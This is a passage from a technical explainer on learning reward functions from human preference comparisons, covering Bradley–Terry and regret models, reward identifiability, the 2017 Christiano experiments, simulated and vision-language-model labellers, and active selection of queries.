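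They also trained an *ensemble* of three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. They rescaled each network's output and averaged the results, which cancels some of their individual errors. Where the networks' outputs differ, the answers so far don't determine the reward, and a program can use these differences to choose its next question.

Training several networks takes time, and faster ways to measure uncertainty now exist. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train one network and keep a Gaussian distribution over 200 directions in which its parameters can vary. They update this distribution once for each new answer, without retraining on earlier ones. With 60 simulated answers on each of 12 control tasks, the method was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted held-out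 answers at least as well. However, policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method was used. With answers from crowdworkers, none of the methods tested predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers' preferences.

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for mistakes when two clips are similar. In the human tests of *S-EPOA* (2024), labels matched the true reward less often as the two clips' returns got closer. But people also sometimes press the wrong key when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05.

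The allowance matters most for large errors. Suppose the model predicts that one clip's return is higher by 10 and the person picks the other clip. Without the allowance, the loss is about 10 and its derivative with respect to each return has a magnitude of almost 1. With it, the loss is about 3 and the magnitude is less than 0.001, so the answer has almost no effect on the fit. A correct answer would have just as little effect if the model's prediction were confident but wrong.

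*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) instead replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that levels off as the difference in return grows. The paper proves that, in the limit where this loss only counts correctly ranked pairs, label errors don't change the best-fitting reward, provided each pair's error rate is below one half. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee. But a loss that only counts pairs has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training has to use a smoother version, for which the proof doesn't strictly hold. In tests on a simulated lunar lander, a reaching arm and a hopping robot, the smoother version did at least as well as cross-entropy.

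### What the answers leave open

Because P depends only on R₁ − R₂, adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change it. If the program raises the reward of every time step by 0.1, the returns of two 20-step clips both rise by 2, and the predicted answer stays the same. This shift is harmless if all attempts have the same length. But if the robot can finish early, adding 0.1 per step favors longer attempts, and subtracting 0.1 favors shorter ones. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and removed variable-length episodes from their tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a second round of questions about segment pairs chosen to resolve the shift.

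If β is unknown, the comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, because larger rewards with a proportionally smaller β predict the same answers. A planner that maximises only the learned return chooses the same path at any scale. The scale matters when the designer adds another term to the objective, such as a penalty for energy use.

Designers usually set the reward's scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues scaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 in the robot tasks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scales the reward behind its simulated labeller so that the average preference probability is 0.9. A raw score from a reward model fitted to comparisons has no absolute meaning, so *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging the model by its predictions on held-out pairs and by the behaviour it leads to.

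*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward remain undetectable even with unlimited answers and a known β. One such change is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state s a number h(s) and adds h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions sum to h at the end minus h at the start. For example, if h is 5 when the cup is halfway across the desk and 0 at both ends, the robot earns an extra 5 on the first half of the trip and loses 5 on the second, so every complete trip has the same return as before.

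Comparisons of complete trips from one starting point can't reveal potential shaping, but comparisons that include clips ending halfway can. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if people compare all possible segments, including those of different lengths, the only rewards left undetermined are those for transitions that can't happen. Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it doesn't matter for a planner that looks to the end of the task. But a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may not get past the halfway point.

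A person who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who does, because perfect answers show only how the person ranks the paths. The careful person would rank the middle path (1.04) first, the wide one (0.92) second and the direct one (0.76) last, and would give the same answers if the wide path were worth 0.77. Suppose the arm can either take the wide path for certain or use a faulty motor that produces the middle or the direct path with equal probability. The motor is worth 0.90 on average, so the wide path is the better choice if its value is 0.92, but the motor is better if that value is 0.77. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that error-free comparisons aren't always enough to compute the best policy when outcomes are random. Noisy answers also reveal the size of each gap, through how often people choose each option, but only if their errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

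### When the surroundings change

Rewards for things that can't happen now can matter when the surroundings change. Suppose a low shelf above the desk keeps the arm from lifting the cup over the laptop. The reward has a third feature, height, which is 0 in every clip. Reward A has the careful weights and ignores height, and reward B has the same weights plus a weight of 1 on height.

| Path | Progress | Clearance | Height | Return under A | Return under B |
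|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Wide | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Over the laptop, once the shelf is gone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

While the shelf is there, A and B assign the same probability to every answer, so no number of questions can distinguish them. After someone removes the shelf, a planner using A still takes the middle path, but one using B carries a full cup of coffee over the laptop. Regularisation would favour A because its weights are smaller, but it would do so just as strongly if the person did want the cup held high.

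This problem is worse with demonstrations. Suppose a fast movement spills the coffee half the time. One reward gives +1 for a dry arrival and −1 for a spill, another gives 0 in both cases, and both give a slow movement −0.2. The fast movement is worth 0 on average under either reward, so noisily rational people with these two rewards would demonstrate the same behaviour. If a fuller cup raises the chance of a spill to 90 percent, the fast movement is worth −0.8 under the first reward and still 0 under the second, so moving slowly is now better only under the first. Comparisons between a dry clip and a spilled one would have distinguished the two rewards, because with β = 1 people with the first reward would choose the dry clip 88 percent of the time and people with the second would choose it 50 percent of the time.

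Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data that depend only on the average value of each action, such as noisily rational demonstrations. A reward that fits such data perfectly can give an action any average value wherever the dynamics have changed. The result applies to rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

A limited number of answers may leave the reward undetermined even for things that can happen. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every question pairs a large red box with a small blue one, a model that scores red boxes higher fits the answers perfectly, but it may later lead the robot to choose a small red box over a large blue one. The paper's method also collects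 a short reason for the choice, such as that the box is large, and trains the model to explain the choice using the part of its input that matches the reason. In tests where such coincidences no longer held, this method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods it was compared with. A designer who controls the questions and suspects that colour is a problem could also vary colour and size independently.

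### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the full procedure on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, without giving the agent the true reward. The agent trained on the current reward model while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the program refitted the reward model to their answers. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also removed hints from the tasks, such as the score on the Atari screens, which they blacked out, and the ending of an episode when a robot fell over.

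With 700 human answers per task, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in most cases, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated answers, they did slightly better on average than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward also gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes it easier to learn from. Human answers were 50% to 100% as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant. There, human feedback clearly beat simulated feedback, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

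The Atari games needed more answers. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved a great deal but did not reach that level. With 5,500 human answers, it often performed about as well as with 40 percent fewer simulated ones, but it failed to complete the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human answers outperformed the standard algorithm trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

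Each result with human answers comes from a single run, whereas nearly all the results with simulated answers or the true reward are averages of three to five runs. One of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks. The contractors had detailed instructions, which for the one-legged Hopper were to judge first how far the robot had moved to the right and then, if the clips were roughly tied, how high it was. The benchmark experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a known goal to a network, which is easier than discovering what someone wants when they can't put it into words.

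The tests of new behaviours come closer to that harder problem. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a car learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves, and there was no true reward to measure the results against.

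They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated answers. Training the network to predict numerical scores instead of comparisons worked much worse for the robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

Collecting all the answers at the beginning also did badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally could repeat endlessly. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. As the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips had never shown and maximised the incomplete reward there. In the full method, a quarter of the robot comparisons used clips from the untrained agent, and the rest were collected at a gradually falling rate during training.

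### What later work has kept

According to Muslimani and colleagues, most later methods follow this procedure closely and add only ways to reduce the number of answers or improve the policy training. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the same loop of sampling comparisons, fitting the reward and training the policy. Zhou and Biyik even use a network of the same size, two layers of 64 units, with the Bradley–Terry loss and segments of 50 steps, but their main experiments take all the segments from existing datasets instead of from an agent in training.

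The larger changes are in what people compare. Torne and colleagues let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each. If one attempt is faster and the other safer, a single overall answer hides the conflict. The program sums the Bradley–Terry losses for all the criteria, and the reward model takes the criterion's name as an input. On four real and two simulated manipulation tasks, this raised performance by 38 percentage points over methods that used overall preferences or only a success signal. For the cup, separate answers about progress and clearance would show which path is better on each, but the designer would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

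*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the 2017 procedure. It trains one reward model for many tasks on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, starting from a model that already processes video and language. The comparisons are labeled automatically. A program pairs a successful attempt with a failed one, or a recording with a partly reversed copy of itself, and treats the first as better. The model also learns to predict how far each frame of a successful attempt has progressed, from 0 to 1. These progress labels fix the zero point and the scale, which comparisons alone leave open. The comparison part takes both videos as input together and predicts which is better without computing two returns, so it isn't a Bradley–Terry model.

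Like the early reward model in Pong, a ready-made reward model of this kind has to score attempts unlike those in its training data. Liang and colleagues include failed attempts in the training data because a robot that is still learning produces many of them. In their tests of policy learning, robots trained with the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots trained with the best alternative.

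## What the answers mean and who gives them

The loss functions in the last section assume that a person compares two clips by adding up the reward in each. If people judge clips in some other way, a program can predict their answers well and still learn something other than their reward.

### Summed reward or regret

Suppose the arm loses one point for every second until the cup arrives, and the cup is six seconds from its destination. In one two-second clip, the arm carries the cup towards the destination, and in another it carries the cup away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time, but almost everyone would choose the first.

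The 2022 paper *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a version of this example on a grid. It calls the sum of rewards within a segment the *partial return*, and proposes that people judge a segment by its *regret* instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the highest return that anyone could expect from state s onwards. If every action has a predictable outcome, the regret of a segment σ is

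regret(σ) = V\*(first state) − [R(σ) + V\*(last state)]

and the probability of choosing σ₁ over σ₂ is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

| Clip | V\* at the start | Return of the clip | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −6 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Away from it | −6 | −2 | −8 | 4 |

The regret model gives the first clip a 98 percent probability of being preferred. In the clip that moves away, the arm wastes two seconds and then needs two more to make up the lost ground.

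The two models sometimes predict opposite preferences. In another of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape reduces the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return. The first clip also has the higher regret, because its last state is so bad.

The two models make the same predictions if outcomes are predictable and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Their predictions therefore match for the direct, middle and wide cup paths, which are complete trips from one starting point. The predictions differ for short clips, the kind of segment most programs since 2017 have shown people.

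When outcomes are random, the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. This measures the quality of the decisions, regardless of luck. Someone who judges by regret rates buying a lottery ticket poorly even if the ticket wins.

Judging by regret would also settle the earlier choice between the wide path and the faulty motor, which error-free rankings of the paths couldn't decide. The motor is worth 0.90 on average. If the wide path is worth 0.92, using the motor has a regret of 0.02 however it turns out, so people who judge by regret prefer a clip of the wide path even to a clip in which the motor gets lucky. If the wide path is worth 0.77, they prefer the motor. The paper proves that unlimited answers based on regret always identify the best policies, even if people never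 make errors. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change answers based on partial return, but the paper shows that it changes answers based on regret whenever it changes which behaviour is best.

### What people did in the delivery game

To test the two models on people, the researchers taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van loses a point or two for most moves, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed workers who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 workers remained.

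When the difference in partial return was held constant, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more. The regret model also predicted held-out answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a probability of roughly 57, 54 and 50 percent, so even the regret model leaves much of what people did unexplained. Part of its remaining loss is unavoidable, because the researchers coded ties as half an answer each way and no model of this kind can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

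With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the partial-return model. With about 180 or more answers, rewards from both models always did. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than random driving.

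All of this comes from one small game in which the researchers told people the value of every event. They made the best route hard to see from most positions, which is a fair test of a model that assumes people can recognise the best behaviour. But people may find it much harder to judge how far a robot's movement falls short of the best possible one.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most programs still assume partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what such a program learns if people actually answer by regret. It learns the *optimal advantage*:

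A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

An action's advantage is 0 if it is the best action in its state and negative otherwise. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages, so the usual loss fits advantages as readily as rewards.

In the example with the clock, the arm loses one point every second, whatever it does. The advantage is 0 for a second of movement towards the destination, −1 for a second of holding still and −2 for a second of movement away. A planner that uses these advantages as rewards still finds the best route, because the highest possible total is 0 and only the best actions achieve it. It also finds the route more easily, since it can pick the best action at each step without looking ahead. Using the advantage as the reward is the potential shaping described in the last section, with V\* as the number assigned to each state.

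Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why partial return has worked so well despite describing people poorly. But it can't explain why simulated answers worked so well for the robots in the 2017 experiments, because those answers came from adding up the true reward.

If the fit adds an undetectable constant error of 1.1 to the learned advantage at every step, holding still earns 0.1 per second, so the arm can collect an unlimited return by never putting the cup down. Knox and colleagues trained policies in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, once by treating the learned advantage as a reward and once by picking the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the direction of the difference matched their prediction, which depended on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop. If it could, it avoided finishing the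 task, and if every loop lost points, it finished as soon as possible.

Adding steps that earn nothing to the end of finished attempts, and including these steps in the comparisons, reduced the problem. It moved the highest advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. An advantage also depends on the surroundings. Moving the laptop can change which action is best in a given position, so the learned advantages go out of date even if the person's preferences stay the same.

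### Why keep the simpler model

Partial return takes much less computation to fit than regret. Computing regret requires V\* for every candidate reward, so each step of the fit contains a planning problem. The 2022 paper avoided solving each one by preparing a set of policies in advance and using the best of them under each candidate reward. This is practical on a grid but difficult for a robot arm with camera images.

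A designer can also try to bring people's answers closer to the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this in the delivery game. Showing people each segment's partial return or regret made their answers follow that number more closely, and the rewards learned from those answers improved. In practice, a designer can't show these numbers, because the reward is unknown. The researchers therefore also trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training changed the answers as intended.

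When people learned a method in one game and used it in another, training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no detectable effect in the new game. People trained in regret also reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that the training tired them out.

This is limited evidence that people can learn to apply partial return. In the first game, training people in partial return made their answers fit the model better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to comparatively poor policies. In both games, people also knew what each event was worth. A labeller watching a robot arm does not have these values, and a designer who had them would not need to ask for comparisons.

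In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a third model, the *bootstrapped return*, in which a person adds the reward in the clip to their own estimate of the reward that will follow. Regret assumes the best possible continuation, whereas this estimate can be wrong. Someone who believes that the arm always steadies itself would hardly mind a clip that ends with the cup tilting. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can infer the person's goals from such choices, whatever the person believes.

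### When two clips look the same

People often can't see a difference between two clips, or don't care about it. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, because its probabilities of preferring each clip always add up to 1. Storing a tie as half a preference for each clip is a workaround.

Bıyık and colleagues instead let people answer "about equal". They add a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person reliably notices. With returns scaled by β, the probabilities are

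P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β(R₁ − R₂)))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + β(R₁ − R₂)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

The three probabilities add up to 1. If δ is 0, the third is 0 and the other two follow the usual formula. The table shows the probabilities when a person compares the middle path with the wide one, for β = 5 and δ = 0.5.

| Weighting | Middle is better | Wide is better | About equal |
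|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Balanced | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A careful person is nearly five times as likely to answer "about equal" as a hurried one, and 1.5 times as likely as a balanced one. Under the half-and-half rule, a tie would favour careful over balanced by a factor of only 1.24. When δ is small, a tie counts in the formula almost as two full answers, one in each direction, whereas the half-and-half rule counts it as two half answers.

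The designer has to set δ or estimate it, and people differ in how readily they answer "about equal." Even two identical paths would get that answer only 24 percent of the time with δ = 0.5, compared with 76 percent with δ = 2. If the program assumes the smaller value and the person behaves according to the larger one, the program will overestimate how strongly an "about equal" answer indicates that the two paths have similar rewards.

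### Simulated labellers and their faults

Human answers are slow to collect, so most experiments use a *simulated labeller*, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward. The simplest version always chooses the clip with the higher return. The 2021 benchmark *B-Pref*, by Lee, Smith and colleagues, adds human-like faults to this program. The program can choose noisily, call a tie when two returns are close, give the wrong answer at random, skip questions and give more weight to the end of a clip.

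Random wrong answers slow learning down, but they don't usually change which reward fits best if there are enough answers and the program allows for them. Short-sightedness is a systematic error. B-Pref's short-sighted labeller gives more weight to the end of a clip by scoring it as

Σ γ^(H−t) r(sₜ, aₜ)

where H is the number of steps and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and 20 steps, a spill in the first step counts only 13.5 percent as much as a spill in the last. If the program cuts clips at random points, the same event appears early in some and late in others, so much of this bias should average out. It will not average out in comparisons of whole attempts, where picking up the cup always comes first. The fitted reward would then undervalue a careful pick-up however many answers the labeller gave.

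The labeller skips a question when neither clip earns enough reward. This removes many comparisons from the start of training, when the agent rarely does anything useful. The remaining answers are sound, but they give little information about poor behaviour, and the policy can later exploit the reward model's mistakes about it.

Such tests can show whether a learning method breaks down under a particular fault, but not whether people have that fault or add up rewards at all. In the 2022 paper's simulated experiments, each model learned from answers that followed its own formula. The regret model did better at every training set size, but only the human answers could show which model describes people better.

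Simulated mistakes are also usually independent of one another, whereas people's mistakes often have a common cause. If the arm hides the cup from the camera, every labeller may miss the same spill, and collecting more answers will not correct the error. A simulated labeller has a fixed reward from the start, while people may decide what matters as they watch. The direct comparisons by Christiano and colleagues and by Zhou and Biyik are another reason for caution, since human answers were mostly less useful or harder to predict than simulated ones.

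### Letting people name the criteria

Some of the disagreement between answers comes from the question. If one robot picks up a slice of toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and another uses a spatula but drops the toast, two sensible people could disagree about which attempt is better overall. Torne and colleagues avoid this problem in *Freeform Preference Learning* by collecting separate judgments.

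The reward model is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It receives the camera images and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Its score for attempt ξ on criterion l is a sum over time steps:

R(ξ | l) = Σ g(o₁, …, oₜ, l)

Here o₁, …, oₜ are the images up to time t and g is the network's output. If the person chose attempt ξ⁺ over ξ⁻ on criterion l, that answer adds

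−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(R(ξ⁺ | l) − R(ξ⁻ | l))))]

to the Bradley–Terry loss. The program drops ties. Because the criterion's name is part of the input, "fast" and "speed" can share what the model has learned, which would be impossible with a separate network for each label.

The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with four tasks: putting a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. The table shows success rates in percent, from 20 trials of each method on each task.

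| Training data | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall preference, three to six times as many pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Preference on each criterion | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

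The gain of 38 percentage points is the average gap between the last row and the best alternative across these four real tasks. The fourth row is the most informative comparison. Collecting many more overall judgments hardly helped, which suggests that the new method's advantage doesn't come simply from getting several answers per pair. The cube task also favours the new method because its criteria include a separate one for each bowl, while a single overall score doesn't specify which bowl the robot should use this time.

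The simulated results are more mixed. In one task, the robot had to put bread and a can into the right boxes in the right order. The new method succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for learning from the larger set of overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. In the other task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, although all the fast demonstrations used the left-hand peg. The new method completed about 60 percent more work in the same time than learning from the larger set of overall preferences did.

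Part of the benefit comes from how the policy uses the scores. Torne and colleagues give the policy a target score for each criterion. When they instead weighted the training examples by the average of the same scores, success on the bread-and-can task fell to 18 percent.

People named their own criteria mainly in the toast task, where 295 pairs produced about 1,480 answers under 41 labels, many of them synonyms. In the other three real tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance. As the robot got better at folding shorts, attention shifted from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment.

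Each answer took a little over half as long as an overall judgment, because one viewing of the videos was enough for several answers. A pair with five criteria therefore took about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall question. By this estimate, the toast answers took roughly half as much time as the larger set of overall judgments, and they produced a far better policy.

However, answers about separate criteria don't determine how to weigh one criterion against another. Hurried, balanced and careful people would give identical answers about progress and clearance, so the program could never distinguish them. In this method, whoever sets the target scores decides the trade-off. To learn the trade-off from the person, the program would still need some overall comparisons.

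### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can also answer the comparisons in place of a person. In RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method, the program shows the model two images of a task and asks what is happening in each and whether one achieves a stated goal better than the other. A second prompt includes the model's reply and asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if the model is unsure. The program then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to these labels.

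Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a study from August 2026, tested whether the model could rank several images at once. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna three, four or five images and asked for a complete ranking from best to worst, even if the differences were subtle. To fit the ranking, they used the *Plackett–Luce model*, which treats it as a series of choices. The labeller chooses the best image from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

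P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂ ≻ … ≻ ξ_K) = Π exp(R(ξₖ)) / Σ exp(R(ξⱼ))

The product runs over the positions k = 1 to K, and each sum covers the items not yet chosen, from j = k to K. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For the cup paths with β = 5, a careful person gives the order middle, wide, direct with probability 0.56 × 0.69 = 0.38, and a balanced person with probability 0.18.

The experiments used three tasks with a simulated robot arm. Each method in the table received four pairs or four groups of images per training round. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The oracle row is the study's benchmark for perfect feedback.

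| Labels | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of four, fitted whole | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Single pairs, one prompt | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Single pairs, two prompts (RL-VLM-F) | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Oracle | 86 | 100 | 88 |

On the drawer task, the model's labels were as useful as perfect feedback. On the door and button tasks, the best setting of any method reached only about half the oracle's success rate. Results varied too much between runs to show which method was best. On the door, for example, single pairs with one prompt gave success rates from 0 to 100 percent. No difference between fitting whole rankings and splitting them into pairs remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

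Longer rankings didn't reliably help either. Rankings of five, split into pairs, worked well on the drawer task but led to only 7 percent success on the button task. Asking for only one ranking of three images per round cut model calls from 728 to 182, but success on the drawer task fell to 49 percent, with one run at 0 percent and another at 85 percent.

These success rates are only indirect evidence about the labels. Katkuri and colleagues don't report how often the model agreed with the true reward or with people, so a poor result could come from wrong labels, too few labels or unstable policy training. They also don't test whether the order of the images affects the answer. Random sampling gives some protection against such a bias. Suppose a model's bias towards the first image equals 1 on the scale of returns, and one image is truly better by 0.5. The model picks the better image 82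 percent of the time when it comes first and 38 percent when it comes second, an average of 60 percent. An unbiased labeller would pick it 62 percent of the time, so random order turns the bias into a little extra noise. If the program always put the newest attempt second, the bias would count against every new attempt. A designer can check a pair by asking twice with the images swapped, but checking every order of five images would take 120 queries.

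The labels depended heavily on the camera view. The researchers had to try several camera positions, made the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the scene, and found that the models they tried struggled with grasping. They then chose tasks where progress was easy to see, so the results probably overstate how well the approach works on an arbitrary task. But they also ran GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, so the results may understate what that model can do. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies in preliminary tests.

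### Taking the person out of the loop

The prompts in that study already contain much of the reward. In the button prompt, the model must rank images by the length of the exposed grey shaft and ignore the position of the fingertip unless the lengths are tied. In the door prompt, it must judge the angle of the door, not the position of the gripper. The model measures a property that the designer has chosen. This is useful when the property is easy to describe but hard to compute from an image, but it is a much narrower task than working out what someone wants.

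In the cup example, a designer might write "carry the cup to the other side of the desk". A model that follows this instruction literally would rank the images by progress, and the program would learn the hurried weighting. Adding "keep away from the laptop" would make clearance count too but, like the spoken instructions in *Masked IRL*, would not specify how much. The model would have to guess that weight, so it would give the same answers for a careful owner and a balanced one.

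Single images leave out other things that people notice. A picture of a full cup doesn't show whether the arm moved smoothly, and a picture of toast on a plate doesn't show whether the gripper touched the toast. Longer recordings could supply this information, but somebody would still have to say that it matters, as people did in the toast task when they brought up hygiene unprompted.

A model can answer thousands of questions, but any error in how it interprets the goal will affect all its answers. Collecting more labels from the same model and prompt reduces random noise but doesn't correct this error. If the model does most of the labelling, the most valuable questions to ask a person are about trade-offs that the prompt doesn't resolve, such as whether to take the direct path or the wide one.

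## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A person may answer only a few dozen questions before losing patience, so it matters which pairs of trajectories the program shows. The simplest approach is to draw pairs at random, but many random pairs give little information about the reward. In some, one trajectory is worse under every reward that is still plausible, so the answer is predictable. In others, the two trajectories are so alike that the person has to guess.

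The cup example contains a pair of the first kind. After the demonstration of the middle path, DemPref's shortcut gave a probability of 0.23 to the hurried weighting, 0.39 to the balanced one and 0.38 to the careful one. All three rank the middle path above the wide one. If the program asks about these two paths, it can predict with 89 percent confidence that the person will choose the middle one, so it learns little when they do.

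In *active learning*, the program estimates how useful each possible question would be and asks the most useful one. Ideally, it would plan a series of questions, each depending on the earlier answers. This is computationally intractable in general, so in practice the program chooses one question at a time and updates the belief after each answer.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed choosing the question that removes the most *volume* from the belief. The belief starts with a total volume of 1, spread over the possible weights w. An answer q multiplies the belief in each w by P(q | w), which is at most 1, so the total shrinks to

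p(q) = Σ b(w) P(q | w)

This is also the probability that the program gave the answer beforehand. The answer removes a volume of 1 − p(q), and the average over the possible answers is

expected volume removed = Σ p(q) (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)²

For two options, this equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restates the original rule, which differs slightly. It maximises the smaller of the two volumes that the answers could remove, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Both versions favour questions for which the program estimates p to be close to 1/2.

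Sadigh and colleagues also had the program construct the trajectories, by searching the continuous space of movements that the dynamics allow. In a driving simulation, this method learned the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories for them.

But the answer to a question about two identical trajectories is also a toss-up. Every weighting then gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so p = 1/2. Since

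2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

no pair can score more than 1/2, and an identical pair reaches that maximum. The same holds for K options. The squares of K probabilities that add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1/K, so no question can score more than 1 − 1/K, and K copies of one trajectory reach this limit. A question that can't teach the program anything therefore gets the highest possible score.

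Bıyık and colleagues published this proof. One line of their version squares the probabilities before averaging them over the belief, which doesn't match the formula their program computes, but a pair of identical trajectories reaches the maximum either way. An earlier paper, *Asking Easy Questions* by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), explains that the method still worked in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at a local maximum, which may be more informative than the global one.

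The local maximum can still be a poor question. The 2019 paper gives the example of a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To halve the range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly reliable answer would rule out half of the range, but no one can see the difference between the two speeds.

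An "about equal" option prevents the worst case, in which a pair of identical trajectories gets the top score. With a threshold δ of 1, people shown such a pair would choose "about equal" 46 percent of the time and each trajectory 27 percent of the time, and a pair gets the top score only when all the answers are equally likely.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with *information gain*, the average amount by which an answer reduces the entropy of the belief. With logarithms to base 2, entropy comes in bits: a toss-up between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is

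I = H(w) − Σ p(q) H(w | q)

where H(w) is the entropy of the current belief and H(w | q) is the entropy after answer q. By Bayes' rule, an answer changes the belief in w by the factor P(q | w) / p(q). Substituting this factor into the formula gives an equivalent one in terms of answers:

I = H(q) − Σ b(w) H(q | w)

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weightings the person might have. This second term is high when someone who knows exactly what they want would still find the two options nearly equal.

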